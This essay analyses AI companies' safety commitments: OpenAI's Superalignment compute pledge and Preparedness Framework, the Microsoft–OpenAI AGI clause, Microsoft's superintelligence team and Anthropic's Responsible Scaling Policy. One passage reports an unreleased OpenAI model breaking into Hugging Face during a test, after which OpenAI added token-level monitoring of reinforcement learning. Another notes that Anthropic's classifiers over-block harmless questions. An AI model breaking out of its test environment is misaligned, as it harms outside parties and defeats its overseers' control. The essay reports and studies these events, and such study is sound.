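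The promise was less clear than it sounded. One of Kahn's sources said that nobody ever told the team how to calculate the 20%. Suppose OpenAI had secured 100 units of compute by July 2023:

| Reading | First three years | Fourth year |
|---|---|---|
| 20% every year | 20 units a year | 20 units |
| 5% a year, adding up to 20% | 5 units a year | 5 units |
| Most of it at the end | 1 or 2 units a year | 14 to 17 units |

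The fifth that OpenAI promised was also a share of the compute it had "secured to date", not of all its future compute. If OpenAI doubled its compute the next year, the 5 units in the middle row would be only 2.5% of the new total.

A share of 1% or 2% in the first year fits the last row, so the small allocation alone did not prove that OpenAI had broken its promise. But OpenAI disbanded the team of about 25 people in May 2024, ten months into the four years and days after Sutskever and Leike left, so the team could not receive the rest of its share. OpenAI could still have used the compute for the same research elsewhere, since it reassigned the remaining members and some kept working on similar projects. To show that it had kept the promise, OpenAI would have to publish how much compute it used for that research.

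Kahn's sources were anonymous because they feared losing their jobs or their shares in the company. But Leike complained under his own name that his team had sometimes been "struggling for compute" and that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products".

OpenAI did not answer Kahn's questions, but Altman and Brockman replied to Leike on X. They thanked him and said that OpenAI had to keep improving its safety work as the stakes rose with each new model. They called for rigorous testing and "a very tight feedback loop". In the passages Kahn quotes, they neither dispute the shortage of chips nor say what happened to the 20%. They wanted OpenAI to put more effort into testing the models it was building and less into theories about controlling future ones, which was the work Superalignment had been set up to do.

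Leike blamed products, but office politics may also have mattered. Sutskever had voted to fire Altman in November 2023 and never came back to work after Altman returned. Five of Kahn's sources said the team's trouble getting chips grew worse from then on. The team had lost the only member with enough influence to win arguments about compute. Another source said the trouble had existed from the beginning, which fits Leike's explanation better. In either case, the team still lost out when chips were allocated, even though it had its own staff and leaders, in line with Holmström and Milgrom's remedy.

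More safety researchers left in the following months. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, estimated in *Exodus at OpenAI* (Goldman, 2024) that only about 16 of the roughly 30 people who had worked on AGI safety remained. He thought those leaving were "just people sort of individually giving up". OpenAI answered that it was proud of its record of "providing the most capable and safest AI systems". Kokotajlo is a critic of the company, but Goldman names eight people who had left after Sutskever and Leike.

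OpenAI did later use a large amount of compute for safety, but for a different purpose. In July 2026, one of its unreleased models broke into the AI company Hugging Face during a test. *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI then required new monitoring for all reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) on models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol. The monitoring checks every token and aims to raise an alarm within 30 minutes. It adds roughly 20% to the compute the work needs.

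The two figures are measured against different totals, so OpenAI was not belatedly keeping its promise to Superalignment. But it accepted a substantial and continuing burden after an embarrassing accident with a model it was already using, having been unwilling to give up much for research whose benefits might not appear for years. Jakub Pachocki, its chief scientist, said OpenAI had not been monitoring the model that escaped because it had underestimated what the model could do.

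### How long to test

The Financial Times reported in April 2025 that OpenAI had given testers less than a week to check an upcoming major model, less time than for earlier releases. Its sources also said that OpenAI now ran many safety tests on versions of a model earlier than the one it released. *OpenAI says it may adjust its safety requirements* (2025) describes these reports and notes that OpenAI disputes that it has compromised on safety. The Decoder's *OpenAI updates risk framework to assess advanced AI capabilities* mentions reports that safety reviews had become much shorter since GPT-4.

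OpenAI said it needed less testing time because it had better methods. The *Preparedness Framework* (2025), published the same month, attributes the company's more frequent releases to advances in reasoning, which could give a model new abilities with less training than before. OpenAI therefore wanted automated tests that could keep up with the releases.

These tests use tasks that stand in for a dangerous ability. OpenAI decides beforehand which score would suggest that a model has reached a threshold. It must run the tests on every model that the framework covers. The slower methods include laboratory studies, outside assessments and attempts by human experts to draw out dangerous behavior. OpenAI uses these when its Safety Advisory Group, a committee of the company's own leaders, asks for more evidence. The framework's testing rules do not set a minimum number of days.

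A week may have been enough. If testers have a 10% chance each week of finding a particular dangerous flaw, they have about a 57% chance of finding it within eight weeks. Automated tests could make up the difference by doing eight weeks' worth of the same searching in one. They would help much less with a flaw that only an experienced biologist would notice, or one that appears only after people have used the model for a long time.

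Testing an earlier version is harder to defend under OpenAI's own framework, whose tests are supposed to estimate what an attacker could get out of the "deployment candidate model", the version OpenAI plans to release. An earlier version is good enough if later training changed little, but testers can't know that without testing the later version too.

OpenAI also has a more general argument for releasing models sooner. *How we think about safety and alignment* explains that the company used to expect AGI to arrive in a single leap. Under that view, it made sense to treat even weak models with great caution, and OpenAI at first withheld GPT-2. It now expects the first AGI to be "just one point along a series of systems of increasing usefulness". If so, people can learn how to make the next model safe by using the current one. OpenAI concludes that "deployment aids rather than opposes safety".

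The argument for early release is serious, and it makes racing and safety look much more compatible than they do in the race model. Companies do discover things from millions of users that they would never have found by themselves. But the argument works best for mistakes that people can correct. The Preparedness Framework tracks dangers whose harm would be immediate or impossible to repair, and it defines severe harm as thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. The argument gives little reason to shorten the tests for these dangers, because nobody should want to discover them through a release.

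In 2025, OpenAI had wanted faster tests to keep up with its releases, but by November 2026 it was holding releases back for tests. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) says that the company now demands safety cases and stronger evidence of good behavior throughout training, and that "these requirements slow the pace of model releases". A model must pass a safety review before it moves from research to use by employees, and another before it reaches customers. OpenAI dates the stricter rules to the Hugging Face incident, so the incident explains the change better than the goal of safe AGI, which OpenAI already had.

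### When a rival has weaker safeguards

The Preparedness Framework also contains OpenAI's competitor clause. Another developer might release a model with a High or Critical level of dangerous ability and fail to protect it as well as OpenAI has promised to protect its own. If OpenAI can "rigorously confirm" that this has happened, it may lower the safeguards it requires for the same kind of danger. It has to meet three conditions:

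- It judges that the change does not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm.
- It publicly acknowledges the change.
- It keeps its safeguards more protective than the other developer's, and shares information to support this claim.

The third condition is meant "to avoid a race to the bottom on safety". It would probably stop a race some way above the bottom. If Larkfield had the same clause, it could not lower its safety standards to match its careless rival's, but it could lower them to just above that level. Any other company with the clause could do the same, so one careless developer would set the standard for everyone, with the others only slightly above it.

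The first condition is weaker than it looks because, once a rival has released a poorly protected model, OpenAI could reasonably say that a second one adds little risk. Google's rule on rivals has the same problem.

Public notice is the most valuable condition because it would at least let outsiders object. However, OpenAI may be able to take rivals into account without giving notice. When the Safety Advisory Group decides whether a model's ordinary safeguards are sufficient, it considers, among other things, the "baseline risk" from other companies' models and the protections on them. The framework doesn't attach the three conditions to this judgment, so a rival's careless release could make OpenAI's existing safeguards look sufficient without OpenAI having to announce that it had lowered anything.

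The clause covers all the dangers OpenAI tracks, including AI that speeds up AI research. Google left rivals out of its rules for that danger. In practice, OpenAI's first condition should usually rule out weaker safeguards for that danger too, but the framework would have been better if it had said so.

AI Lab Watch's *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* judged the 2025 version clearly better than its predecessor, partly because it dealt with misaligned models inside the company. But it also called the new framework "underspecified and totally inadequate", and complained that the framework does not state how sure OpenAI must be that its safeguards work. The new version also dropped persuasion as a tracked danger. Goldman and Kahn's *OpenAI updated its safety framework* (2025) reported that OpenAI no longer saw mass manipulation and disinformation as a critical risk. OpenAI said it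 would deal with persuasion through other policies.

The clause was still in force on September 1, 2026. In May, OpenAI (2026) said the Preparedness Framework "remains the foundation" of how it manages the most serious risks. On August 18, it announced that it was rewriting the framework, most of which dated to December 2023 and no longer fitted the systems it was building. Two weeks later, in *Path to Astra*, it still used the framework to rate Astra Critical for cyberattacks. That post links to *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025), OpenAI's announcement of the April 2025 version. The rewrite could change or remove the clause.

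In that version, OpenAI had also written that it expected to update the framework before any of its models reached a Critical level, but one apparently reached that level first. An expectation is weaker than a promise, and OpenAI did add protections for Astra. Still, the episode shows a practical problem with leaving the hardest rules until later, because the company then has to write them while a finished model is waiting.

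By December 2026, OpenAI wanted rules that would also apply to its rivals. Altman and Brockman proposed common standards requiring a company to prove that its safeguards were adequate before any of its models passed an agreed level of ability. According to InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026), OpenAI argued that such standards would keep more careful companies from falling behind. It said that its own pause in training had hurt it competitively, and that it had to make such choices without knowing whether other laboratories applied comparable standards.

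A common standard would deal with a careless rival better than the competitor clause does, because it would make the rival do more instead of giving OpenAI a reason to do less. But OpenAI left open who would enforce the limits. It wanted to base them on perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts the next piece of text, and on other tests. Pachocki admitted that laboratories can hardly compare their perplexity figures, and that the measure misses gains from step-by-step reasoning. Outsiders can't verify the figures OpenAI published, because they come from its internal code.

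### Removing "safely" from the mission

OpenAI's nonprofit has to describe its mission in its yearly tax return. The software developer Simon Willison compared the returns for 2016 to 2024. Willison (2026), in *The evolution of OpenAI’s mission statement*, found six versions:

| Tax years | Wording or change |
|---|---|
| 2016–2017 | OpenAI wants to "help the world build safe AI technology", free of any need for a financial return |
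| 2018–2019 | Drops the plan to work as part of a larger community and share its work openly |
| 2020 | Shortens "humanity as a whole" to "humanity" |
| 2021 | OpenAI now aims to "develop and responsibly deploy safe AI technology" itself |
| 2022–2023 | Adds the word "safely" to its aim of building AI that benefits humanity |
| 2024 | Keeps one sentence, about ensuring that AGI "benefits all of humanity" |

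The last version mentions neither safety nor freedom from the need for a financial return. OpenAI released it in November 2025, after restructuring to give investors ordinary shares. The company had a strong financial reason to restructure, because $6.6 billion it raised in late 2024 would otherwise have turned into debt.

Alnoor Ebrahim, the Tufts University professor who first noticed the change, thinks it is a sign that OpenAI puts profits above the safety of its products. He also says it will be hard to hold the boards accountable for safety if neither the nonprofit's mission nor the company's mentions it. His second point has some support, because the tax authority can use a nonprofit's mission statement to judge whether it is keeping to its mission.

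OpenAI's answer, in its restructuring announcement, is that "the words and approach changed to serve the same goal—benefiting humanity" (quoted in Gioino, 2026, *OpenAI changed its mission statement 6 times in 9 years*).

OpenAI has a better case than its critics acknowledge. Gioino writes that "safely" was in every earlier tax return, but Willison's comparison shows that OpenAI added it only in 2022, and that earlier versions used "safe". The one sentence left in 2024 is also almost the same as the mission in the 2018 Charter, where OpenAI made separate commitments about safety. A company could adopt the short version without caring less about safety.

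OpenAI could add "safely" to its mission in 2022 and later remove it without changing how it operated, so both edits are weak evidence about what the company will do. The mission included the word throughout the ten months when OpenAI was refusing chips to the Superalignment team.

The April 2026 principles changed the emphasis again. Desmarais reads them as giving less weight to AGI and more to spreading the technology widely. Altman had written that month that AGI has a "ring of power" that "makes people do crazy things", and that the solution was for nobody to have the ring. He and Musk had said something similar about Google in 2015. But OpenAI was now one of the most powerful companies in the field, and in the principles it described itself as "a much larger force in the world than it was a few years ago". It promised to be open about when and how its principles might change.

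### The December 2025 code red

In December 2025, after Google's Gemini 3 had beaten OpenAI's best models on several tests, Altman declared a "code red" in a memo to staff that The Wall Street Journal obtained. He told them to improve ChatGPT, even if this delayed advertising, a personal assistant and other projects. Citing the Journal, Tangermann writes in *Details Emerge on Sam Altman's Panic Sweats* that OpenAI might also pause its video app, Sora, and "may have to pause" its pursuit of AGI.

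If OpenAI had moved researchers and chips from AGI to ChatGPT, it would have put the product first. But the other three projects in these reports are also products. By delaying advertising, OpenAI gave up a new source of income to protect an existing one. Only the possible pause in AGI work bears directly on whether OpenAI put ChatGPT ahead of AGI, and the phrase "may have to" doesn't show that OpenAI had decided to pause.

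Altman wrote that OpenAI should be "at the top of things like LM Arena", a ranking in which users see two models' answers to the same prompt and choose the one they prefer. He also wanted to make better use of signals from users. A model can climb LM Arena by being more pleasant without getting better at most paid work, so someone who cared only about reaching AGI would probably have chosen a different test.

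The target also carried a safety risk. Tangermann warns that training on users' reactions could make ChatGPT more sycophantic, or prone to flatter and agree with people, and that more users could develop severe delusions. OpenAI could check its rank on LM Arena every day, but it would take much longer to learn how many people had been harmed. The employer in Holmström and Milgrom's model has the same problem when it pays a bonus for the one job it can measure.

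Altman could defend the code red as a way of reaching AGI. OpenAI planned to spend well over a trillion dollars on infrastructure in five years, and ChatGPT was its main source of money. Losing ChatGPT users to Google would have left OpenAI with less to spend on research. This defense is plausible, but it would justify almost anything that protects ChatGPT. To test it, we would need to know whether OpenAI returned to its longer-term research once the danger had passed.

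Gemini 3 Pro held first place on Epoch AI's index for only 23 days before OpenAI took it back. OpenAI then trained Astra on more than 100,000 chips, so any pause in its pursuit of AGI can't have lasted long. But a company that only wanted a popular chatbot might also have trained Astra, because customers pay for stronger models.

In *Built for broad benefit*, Altman and Pachocki (June 2026) set three main goals for OpenAI. The first was to build an automated AI researcher, which they thought might be doing a significant part of OpenAI's research by March 2028. The others were to speed up the economy and to give everyone on Earth a "personal AGI".

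The automated researcher looks like a bet on AGI, since its main use is to help build better AI. But Altman and Pachocki wrote that "frontier capability is only part of the job" and that the bigger task was to turn it into tools people can use. A personal AGI would be both what OpenAI has been trying to build since 2015 and the successor to ChatGPT. With that goal, Altman could describe another code red as work on AGI, even if its only effect was to win back customers from Google.

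## Microsoft's contract with OpenAI and what it said about AGI

In August 2025, Altman called AGI "not a super useful term", as The Decoder reported. At the time, Microsoft, OpenAI's biggest outside investor, had a contract under which it could lose its rights to OpenAI's technology if OpenAI reached AGI. The two companies weakened this clause in October 2025 and dropped it in April 2026, so we can compare what Microsoft did before and after.

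### The original clause

Microsoft first invested in OpenAI in July 2019, with $1 billion. OpenAI needed money for compute but thought that building a product to earn that money would change its focus, so it decided to license some of its "pre-AGI technologies" and let Microsoft sell them, according to *Tracking the history of the now-deceased OpenAI Microsoft AGI clause* (Willison, 2026).

Microsoft's commercial rights would lapse once OpenAI achieved AGI. OpenAI could therefore take Microsoft's money without sharing AGI with it. Fortune (2025) reports that OpenAI alone could decide when it had reached AGI, and that Microsoft, which invested more than $13 billion in all, reportedly worried that OpenAI would declare AGI too early.

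Willison recounts a report in The Information that Microsoft and OpenAI agreed in 2023 that OpenAI would have achieved AGI only when its systems were capable of generating the maximum profits owed to its earliest investors, about $100 billion in total.

This definition of AGI is strange because a system that could do most paid work would not count if it cost more to run than it earned, while a much narrower one that sold advertising very well might. It makes more sense as a rule about payment, because Microsoft would lose its license only when OpenAI could afford to pay its early investors in full. Profits are also easier to measure than abilities. But the word "ability" leaves room for argument, since OpenAI could claim that a new system was able to earn $100 billion before it had earned anything.

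The Irish Times' *OpenAI and Microsoft loosen ties in revised AI deal* (2026) instead describes the clause using the Charter's definition of AGI. It is unclear how the two definitions were related.

The contract also barred Microsoft from pursuing AGI research and capped the computing power it could use to train a model, according to Goldman and Kahn (2025) in *Microsoft, freed from relying on OpenAI, joins the race for ‘superintelligence’*. The ban was reportedly to last until 2030 (The Decoder, *Microsoft is reportedly barred from building its own AGI until 2030*).

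OpenAI had a commercial reason to want these limits, because Microsoft had OpenAI's technology and much more money. Keeping a team out also tends to make the race safer in Armstrong and colleagues' race model. The contract was one of the few enforceable limits on who could build AGI, even if its purpose was to protect OpenAI's business.

Microsoft wanted the AGI clause removed. OpenAI needed Microsoft's consent to restructure in 2025, and The Decoder reports that Microsoft withheld that consent as leverage. This is good evidence that Microsoft took the clause seriously, whatever its executives thought of the term "AGI".

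### The October 2025 agreement

The companies reached an agreement on October 28, 2025. Microsoft accepted OpenAI's restructuring and held a stake of about 27%, then worth roughly $135 billion. The agreement kept the AGI clause but required an independent panel of experts to verify any declaration by OpenAI that it had reached AGI. Microsoft's announcement did not name the panel's members or define AGI (Microsoft, 2025).

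Microsoft's rights to OpenAI's models and products now ran through 2032 and included models built after AGI. Its access to OpenAI's research, meaning the confidential methods for developing models, would end sooner, either when the panel verified AGI or after 2030, whichever came first.

Research also included models that OpenAI kept for internal use. If OpenAI built an AGI and used it only to develop better AI, Microsoft might have had no right to it after verification. OpenAI's plan to build an automated AI researcher made this a realistic possibility.

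In return, Microsoft became free to pursue AGI, alone or with other partners. If it used OpenAI's technology to do so before OpenAI declared AGI, it had to keep its models within compute thresholds, which were much higher than the compute used to train the leading models of the time. OpenAI also agreed to buy another $250 billion of services from Azure, Microsoft's cloud, and Microsoft gave up its right of first refusal to supply OpenAI's compute.

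### The April 2026 amendment

In a joint statement in February 2026, Microsoft and OpenAI said that the contract's definition of AGI and the process for verifying it were unchanged, but they abandoned both two months later.

The immediate cause of the renegotiation was that OpenAI wanted to sell products through Amazon's cloud, which Microsoft was concerned might break their contract, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI and Microsoft rewrite their deal*. Altman and Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, reportedly negotiated the new terms themselves. Microsoft (2026) announced them on April 27.

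| Term | October 2025 | April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Microsoft's rights to models and products | Through 2032, exclusive until AGI | Through 2032, not exclusive |
| Microsoft's access to research | Until verified AGI or through 2030 | OpenAI winds it down, except where Microsoft needs it to sell products |
| OpenAI's payments to Microsoft | A share of revenue until verified AGI | The same share through 2030, up to a total cap |
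| Microsoft's payments to OpenAI | 20% of revenue from selling OpenAI's models through Azure | None |
| OpenAI's use of other clouds | Some products | All products, though they normally launch first on Azure |

A person familiar with Microsoft's position told The Irish Times, "We gave up exclusivity in return for certainty", and said the company no longer had to fear that OpenAI would trigger the AGI clause. By then, Microsoft had less to fear from the clause than before. After a verified declaration of AGI, it would have lost exclusivity, research access and its share of OpenAI's revenue, but it would still have had the models. In April, it gave up exclusivity and most of the research access anyway, and kept the revenue share.

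OpenAI therefore got much of what AGI would have brought it, without having to show that it had built AGI. The deal also capped its payments to Microsoft. The Information reported that the cap was $38 billion and would save OpenAI an estimated $97 billion through 2030, according to AI Magazine's *OpenAI Caps Microsoft Revenue Share at US$38bn in New Deal*. By those figures, OpenAI would otherwise have paid about $135 billion, so the cap cuts its payments by more than 70%.

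The April terms appear to be still in force at the end of 2026. Infobae's *Microsoft recibió USD 10.000 millones de OpenAI en un trimestre* (2026) described them as current in late October. Microsoft received $10 billion from OpenAI in the quarter to September 30, almost 11% of its revenue, but did not disclose how much was revenue share and how much was payment for cloud services. Microsoft's stake in OpenAI had fallen to 24%.

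### Who gains from an early or late declaration

| Terms | OpenAI declares AGI early | OpenAI declares AGI late |
|---|---|---|
| Before October 2025 | OpenAI gets full control of its technology and Microsoft loses its license | Microsoft keeps its license for longer |
| October 2025 to April 2026 | If the panel agrees, OpenAI stops sharing revenue and Microsoft loses exclusivity and research access | Microsoft collects revenue and stays exclusive for longer, but loses research access after 2030 |
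| Since April 2026 | No direct gain or loss | No direct gain or loss |

The contract used to give OpenAI a reason to declare AGI early and Microsoft a reason to dispute it. The $100 billion test and later the panel made a false declaration harder, but OpenAI could still have gained by actually building AGI sooner. Since April, the contract has not given OpenAI a reason to declare AGI early or to build it sooner.

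This makes Brockman's welcome to the AGI era in September 2026 a little more credible, even though he had a new model to sell. A year earlier, people might have suspected OpenAI of preparing to cut Microsoft off.

Microsoft's shares in OpenAI matter more now. If OpenAI reaches AGI first, Microsoft will own almost a quarter of the winner. In the race model's terms, Microsoft should therefore have less enmity toward OpenAI than Google does, and take more care. However, Microsoft would presumably still earn more from an AGI of its own.

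### Microsoft's superintelligence team

On November 6, 2025, nine days after the October agreement, Microsoft announced a team to build superintelligence, AI that far exceeds human performance. Its first leader was Mustafa Suleyman, a co-founder of DeepMind who had run Microsoft's consumer AI business since March 2024. He told Goldman and Kahn that the old cap had been "a big limitation" for a company of Microsoft's size. Microsoft was now free to build its own superintelligence while still working closely with OpenAI.

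Axios' *Microsoft launches "Humanist Superintelligence" push* (2025) reports that Karén Simonyan, chief scientist of Microsoft AI, and other core researchers would shift their attention to the new goal. Suleyman said Microsoft had invested heavily in chips for the team but would not give a number. He expected the company to need several years to become fully able to develop frontier AI by itself.

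However, Microsoft had already started to reduce its dependence on OpenAI. Suleyman said it had been working on "self-sufficiency" for about a year, and it had launched its first in-house text, voice and image models shortly before the announcement, according to *Microsoft AI says it’ll make superintelligent AI that won’t be terrible* (Roth, 2025). The old contract had allowed Microsoft to make its own models but barred it from making very large ones or pursuing AGI.

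At its developer conference in 2026, Microsoft presented seven more models, including MAI-Thinking-1, its first reasoning model. By August, Ali Farhadi led the superintelligence team. Foley (2026) reports in *Microsoft 2.5* that Farhadi described the team's long-term mission as self-sufficiency and discussed tuning Microsoft's models for particular industries.

MAI-Base-2, a much larger model, followed on October 15. It has 2.8 trillion parameters, the numbers a model learns in training, and uses 80 billion of them at a time, according to 凤凰网's *微软AI负责人：自研模型MAI-Base-2性能超OpenAI同类，算力仅其四分之一* (2026). It is a base model, which has been through only the first stage of training. Suleyman told employees it was stronger than the base model behind GPT-5.6 Sol and had needed a quarter of the compute.

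Mint's *Microsoft AI CEO claims its model beats OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 using less compute* explains that this result comes from internal tests of how well each model predicts patterns in information. Microsoft made the comparison privately, using technical information it had about OpenAI's models, so outsiders can't repeat it. OpenAI had also already released Astra by then. If accurate, the result would still be remarkable for a company that had been free to build such models for less than a year.

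### When Microsoft says it would stop

Suleyman calls his goal "humanist superintelligence". *Towards Humanist Superintelligence* (Suleyman, 2025) rejects "narratives about a race to AGI" and describes systems with limited autonomy that mostly work in particular fields, such as medicine or clean energy. His example is a diagnostic system that solved 85% of difficult medical cases, while doctors solved at most about 20%. He thinks such systems are easier to control than a general superintelligence because they do less.

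He wants developers to avoid harm first and accelerate second. Yet on the same day he told Goldman and Kahn that "we should be going as fast as possible" within the limits of making sure AI does no harm. The two statements are compatible if the limits are strict. But if nobody knows where the limits are, a company that follows the second statement may behave much like one in a race.

In December 2025, Suleyman promised that Microsoft would not continue to develop "a system that has the potential to run away from us", according to Bloomberg's *Microsoft Pledges to Create ‘Human Aligned’ Super Intelligence* (2025). This is a stronger promise than most companies make, but it is hard to apply. A month earlier, he had written that nobody he had met could give a reassuring answer about how to guarantee that a self-improving superintelligence is safe. Taken literally, his promise would stop Microsoft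 long before it built such a system. If Microsoft means something looser, it needs to say which test result would make it stop and who would decide.

Suleyman's position on machine consciousness, which he explained in November 2026, requires less of Microsoft. According to Business Today's *‘Stop AI development if…*, he has seen no evidence that AI is conscious, but if consciousness emerged in training he "would call for everyone to stop" until developers could design it out. Such a call would not commit Microsoft to stopping if others refused.

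Under its *Frontier Governance Framework* (2026), Microsoft models and tests for high-risk capabilities that could threaten national security or public safety on a large scale. In September 2026, it asked the public to comment on a draft code of conduct for its models. The draft requires the models to accept human intervention and shutdown, and Microsoft has indicated that it would sacrifice some capabilities for such aims, according to TechRadar's *Microsoft’s AI boss warns we’re ‘crossing a threshold’*.

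These promises address loss of control more directly than delaying a release does. But there is no public example of Microsoft stopping a project or weakening a model to keep them. Suleyman described a "collective action problem" in which less safe systems may develop faster, and Microsoft has not explained how far behind a rival it would be willing to fall.

### Did the contract change Microsoft's plans?

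The timing suggests that it did. Microsoft gained the right to pursue AGI by itself on October 28, 2025, and announced a team for that purpose nine days later. Setting up such a team takes longer than that, so Microsoft probably made its plans while negotiating. It may have wanted the new contract partly to carry them out.

There is stronger evidence that the contract held Microsoft back than that the goal of AGI drives the company. Microsoft announced the goal and the team on the same day, about a year after it began working on self-sufficiency. It would have wanted the cap on model size lifted even if it only hoped to make Copilot, its AI assistant, cheaper to run. Reducing its dependence on OpenAI also became more urgent after April 2026, when OpenAI began to wind down the transfer of its research methods to Microsoft.

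It is also hard to say what Microsoft gave up. The company has not disclosed how many chips it uses for training instead of serving Azure's customers. In October 2025, Microsoft exchanged many rights in a single deal, so it is unclear which ones it gave up for the freedom to build AGI. Neither company has published the old cap, which would help to show whether MAI-Base-2 would have exceeded it.

Microsoft has a license to OpenAI's models through 2032 and can use them in its products while its own models catch up. If it keeps spending heavily on frontier research after its models are good enough to replace OpenAI's in those products, the goal of self-sufficiency will no longer explain the spending well. The promise to keep AI under control needs a different test, such as whether Microsoft gives up a profitable model because it can't show that people could shut the model down.

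## Anthropic's pledge to pause and its removal

In September 2023, Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, promised to pause training if its safeguards fell behind its models' abilities. It was much more specific than Microsoft, which has not said which test result would make it stop developing a dangerous model. Anthropic withdrew the promise in February 2026, arguing that one company stopping by itself might make the world less safe.

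### Why Anthropic builds frontier models

Anthropic's leaders believe that AI could do enormous harm, so they need a good reason to build it. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) argues that the size of the risk depends on how developers build AI, and that a careful company can make its rivals' models safer as well as its own. He calls this the "Race to the Top".

Rivals can adopt the safety techniques that Anthropic publishes, and detailed public accounts of the risks help outsiders oversee the industry. Amodei also asks new employees to tell the companies they turned down which responsible practice made them choose Anthropic. He says that once a few have done so, those companies almost always become much more interested in the practice.

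Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) adds that responsible developers would lose the ability to do safety research if they stopped while others continued, presumably because some dangers appear only in the strongest models. Commercial success also gives Anthropic more influence over policy, which even some of its critics accept. And Amodei does not want authoritarian states to build powerful AI first.

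He denies that the Race to the Top means "rushing to build safe AI faster than others can build unsafe AI". But he says it works better if Anthropic leads, and acknowledges that being ahead speeds up the whole field. Anthropic has been less careful about this distinction elsewhere. After AI companies signed a White House accord in September 2026, it commented that "you can't do safety from second place". According to thezvi's *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, Amodei has since agreed that Anthropic could have handled this better.

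The best evidence for the Race to the Top is that other companies published policies like Anthropic's. OpenAI published its framework three months after Anthropic's, and Google DeepMind followed in May 2024. GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* describes such frameworks as a foundation for AI laws in California, New York and the European Union. The British government was also calling for policies of this kind in 2023, so Anthropic isn't solely responsible for their spread. Anthropic has also moved toward its rivals, since OpenAI's framework already had a competitor clause when Anthropic rewrote its policy.

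The argument also has a weakness that is hard to correct from inside the company. In *Anthropic's Safety Superpower*, Thompson (2026) argues that Anthropic's belief in its own commitment to safety gives it license to favor its business aggressively. If commercial success makes the world safer, almost anything that helps Anthropic sell more can count as safety work. A promise to stop in certain circumstances would limit this reasoning.

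### The 2023 policy

Anthropic (2023) based its Responsible Scaling Policy loosely on the US government's rules for handling dangerous germs. It assigned more dangerous models to higher AI Safety Levels (ASLs), which required stronger safeguards. Anthropic used "catastrophe" to mean harm on the scale of thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage, caused directly by an AI model.

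| Level | What the model can do | Protection against theft | Safeguards for use |
|---|---|---|---|
| ASL-1 | Nothing that could cause a catastrophe, like a program that only plays chess | None | None |
| ASL-2 | Shows early signs of dangerous abilities, but too unreliably to be useful | Security against opportunistic attackers | Usage rules, training to refuse harmful requests |
| ASL-3 | Substantially raises the risk of catastrophic misuse, or shows some ability to act by itself | Security that would probably stop criminals and make theft expensive for states | Thorough attacks by expert testers, automatic detection of misuse |
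| ASL-4 | To be defined before Anthropic trained an ASL-3 model | | |

Anthropic had to have the protection against theft ready before it trained a model at the relevant level, and the other safeguards ready before anyone, including its own staff, used the model. It promised to "pause the scaling and/or delay the deployment of new models" if either was not ready. Anthropic's *Responsible Capability Scaling* calls this commitment perhaps the most notable aspect of the policy.

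Anthropic planned to test for the next level each time effective compute grew fourfold, to avoid training a dangerous model by accident. Effective compute counts better training methods as if they were extra chips. The tests were supposed to give a warning at one-sixth of the effective compute at which a model would become dangerous. Suppose the warning comes at 100 units and the danger at 600. In the worst case, Anthropic tests a model just before it reaches 100 units and finds nothing. It tests again just before 400 and gets the warning about 200 units before the model would become dangerous.

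Anthropic then had to put the next level's protections in place or pause training. A pause would last until those protections were in place, unless Anthropic showed that the test had been too cautious and wrote a better one. If the model had already passed the danger point, Anthropic would lock down access to it and consider deleting it.

The policy also addressed financial pressure and competition, which usually make such promises hard to keep. Anthropic said it would manage its finances so that it could afford a pause. It also wrote that other companies' catastrophically risky models did not make it acceptable for Anthropic to have one. The policy let Anthropic loosen the rules in an extreme emergency, such as a rogue state building AI so recklessly that a global catastrophe was imminent, but only after consulting governments.

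### What changed while the pledge stood

Anthropic removed much of this detail before it removed the pledge. In October 2024, it gave up the fixed safety margin because it thought the science of testing was too immature to support one. It also allowed six months instead of three between tests of improvements made after the main training, because frequent testing had left its staff too little time to develop better tests. In March 2025, it dropped the promise to define each level in advance.

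The policy's most important test came in May 2025, when Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with ASL-3 safeguards, which it had not used for any earlier model. Anthropic used them because it could not rule out that Opus 4 could substantially help someone make chemical or biological weapons, though it had not established this. The safeguards included classifiers, programs that check a model's inputs and outputs and block dangerous material.

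Eight days before the release, Anthropic had narrowed the ASL-3 security standard. The standard no longer required protection against sophisticated insiders, such as an employee with the skill to steal a model. Previously, it had explicitly excluded only highly sophisticated insiders working for a state. Anthropic explained that large numbers of people were more likely to get past a model's safeguards with a clever prompt than to obtain a stolen copy. That explanation is reasonable, but the timing makes it hard for Anthropic to show that having to meet the standard by the release played no part in the change.

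It is not clear whether the safeguards delayed Opus 4, but they have been a burden since. Amodei says the classifiers block so many harmless questions that biologists joke about them. He says competitors advertise their own models as more permissive. He also says Anthropic has blocked possible attempts to use its models for biological weapons.

The pledge came before these safeguards, which have lost Anthropic some goodwill and probably some customers, so they meet two of the three conditions for a goal that changed a decision. But Anthropic would have had reason to block such requests anyway, and it kept the classifiers after dropping the pledge. The pledge probably mattered mainly because it set a deadline. Anthropic could not release a model like Opus 4 until it had built the safeguards, and it still describes this "forcing function" as one of the policy's successes.

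Anthropic narrowed its *Responsible Scaling Policy* in May 2025, but the policy still contained a public commitment not to train or deploy potentially catastrophic models without adequate safeguards. There is no public sign that Anthropic ever had to pause training to keep that commitment.

### The February 2026 rewrite

Version 3.0 took effect on February 24, 2026. It separates what Anthropic plans to do by itself from what it thinks every developer should do.

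| Subject | 2023 policy | February 2026 policy |
|---|---|---|
| Safeguards not ready | Anthropic pauses training or delays release | Anthropic promises a delay only in certain situations that depend on its rivals |
| What counts as safe | Specific safeguards for each level | A "strong argument" that the risk is contained, recommended for the whole industry |
| Rivals' dangerous models | No excuse for Anthropic's | Can help to justify going ahead |
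| Preparation | Finances that allow for a pause | A public roadmap of safety goals, which are "not hard commitments" |
| Reporting | Test results, where possible | A report on overall risk every three to six months |

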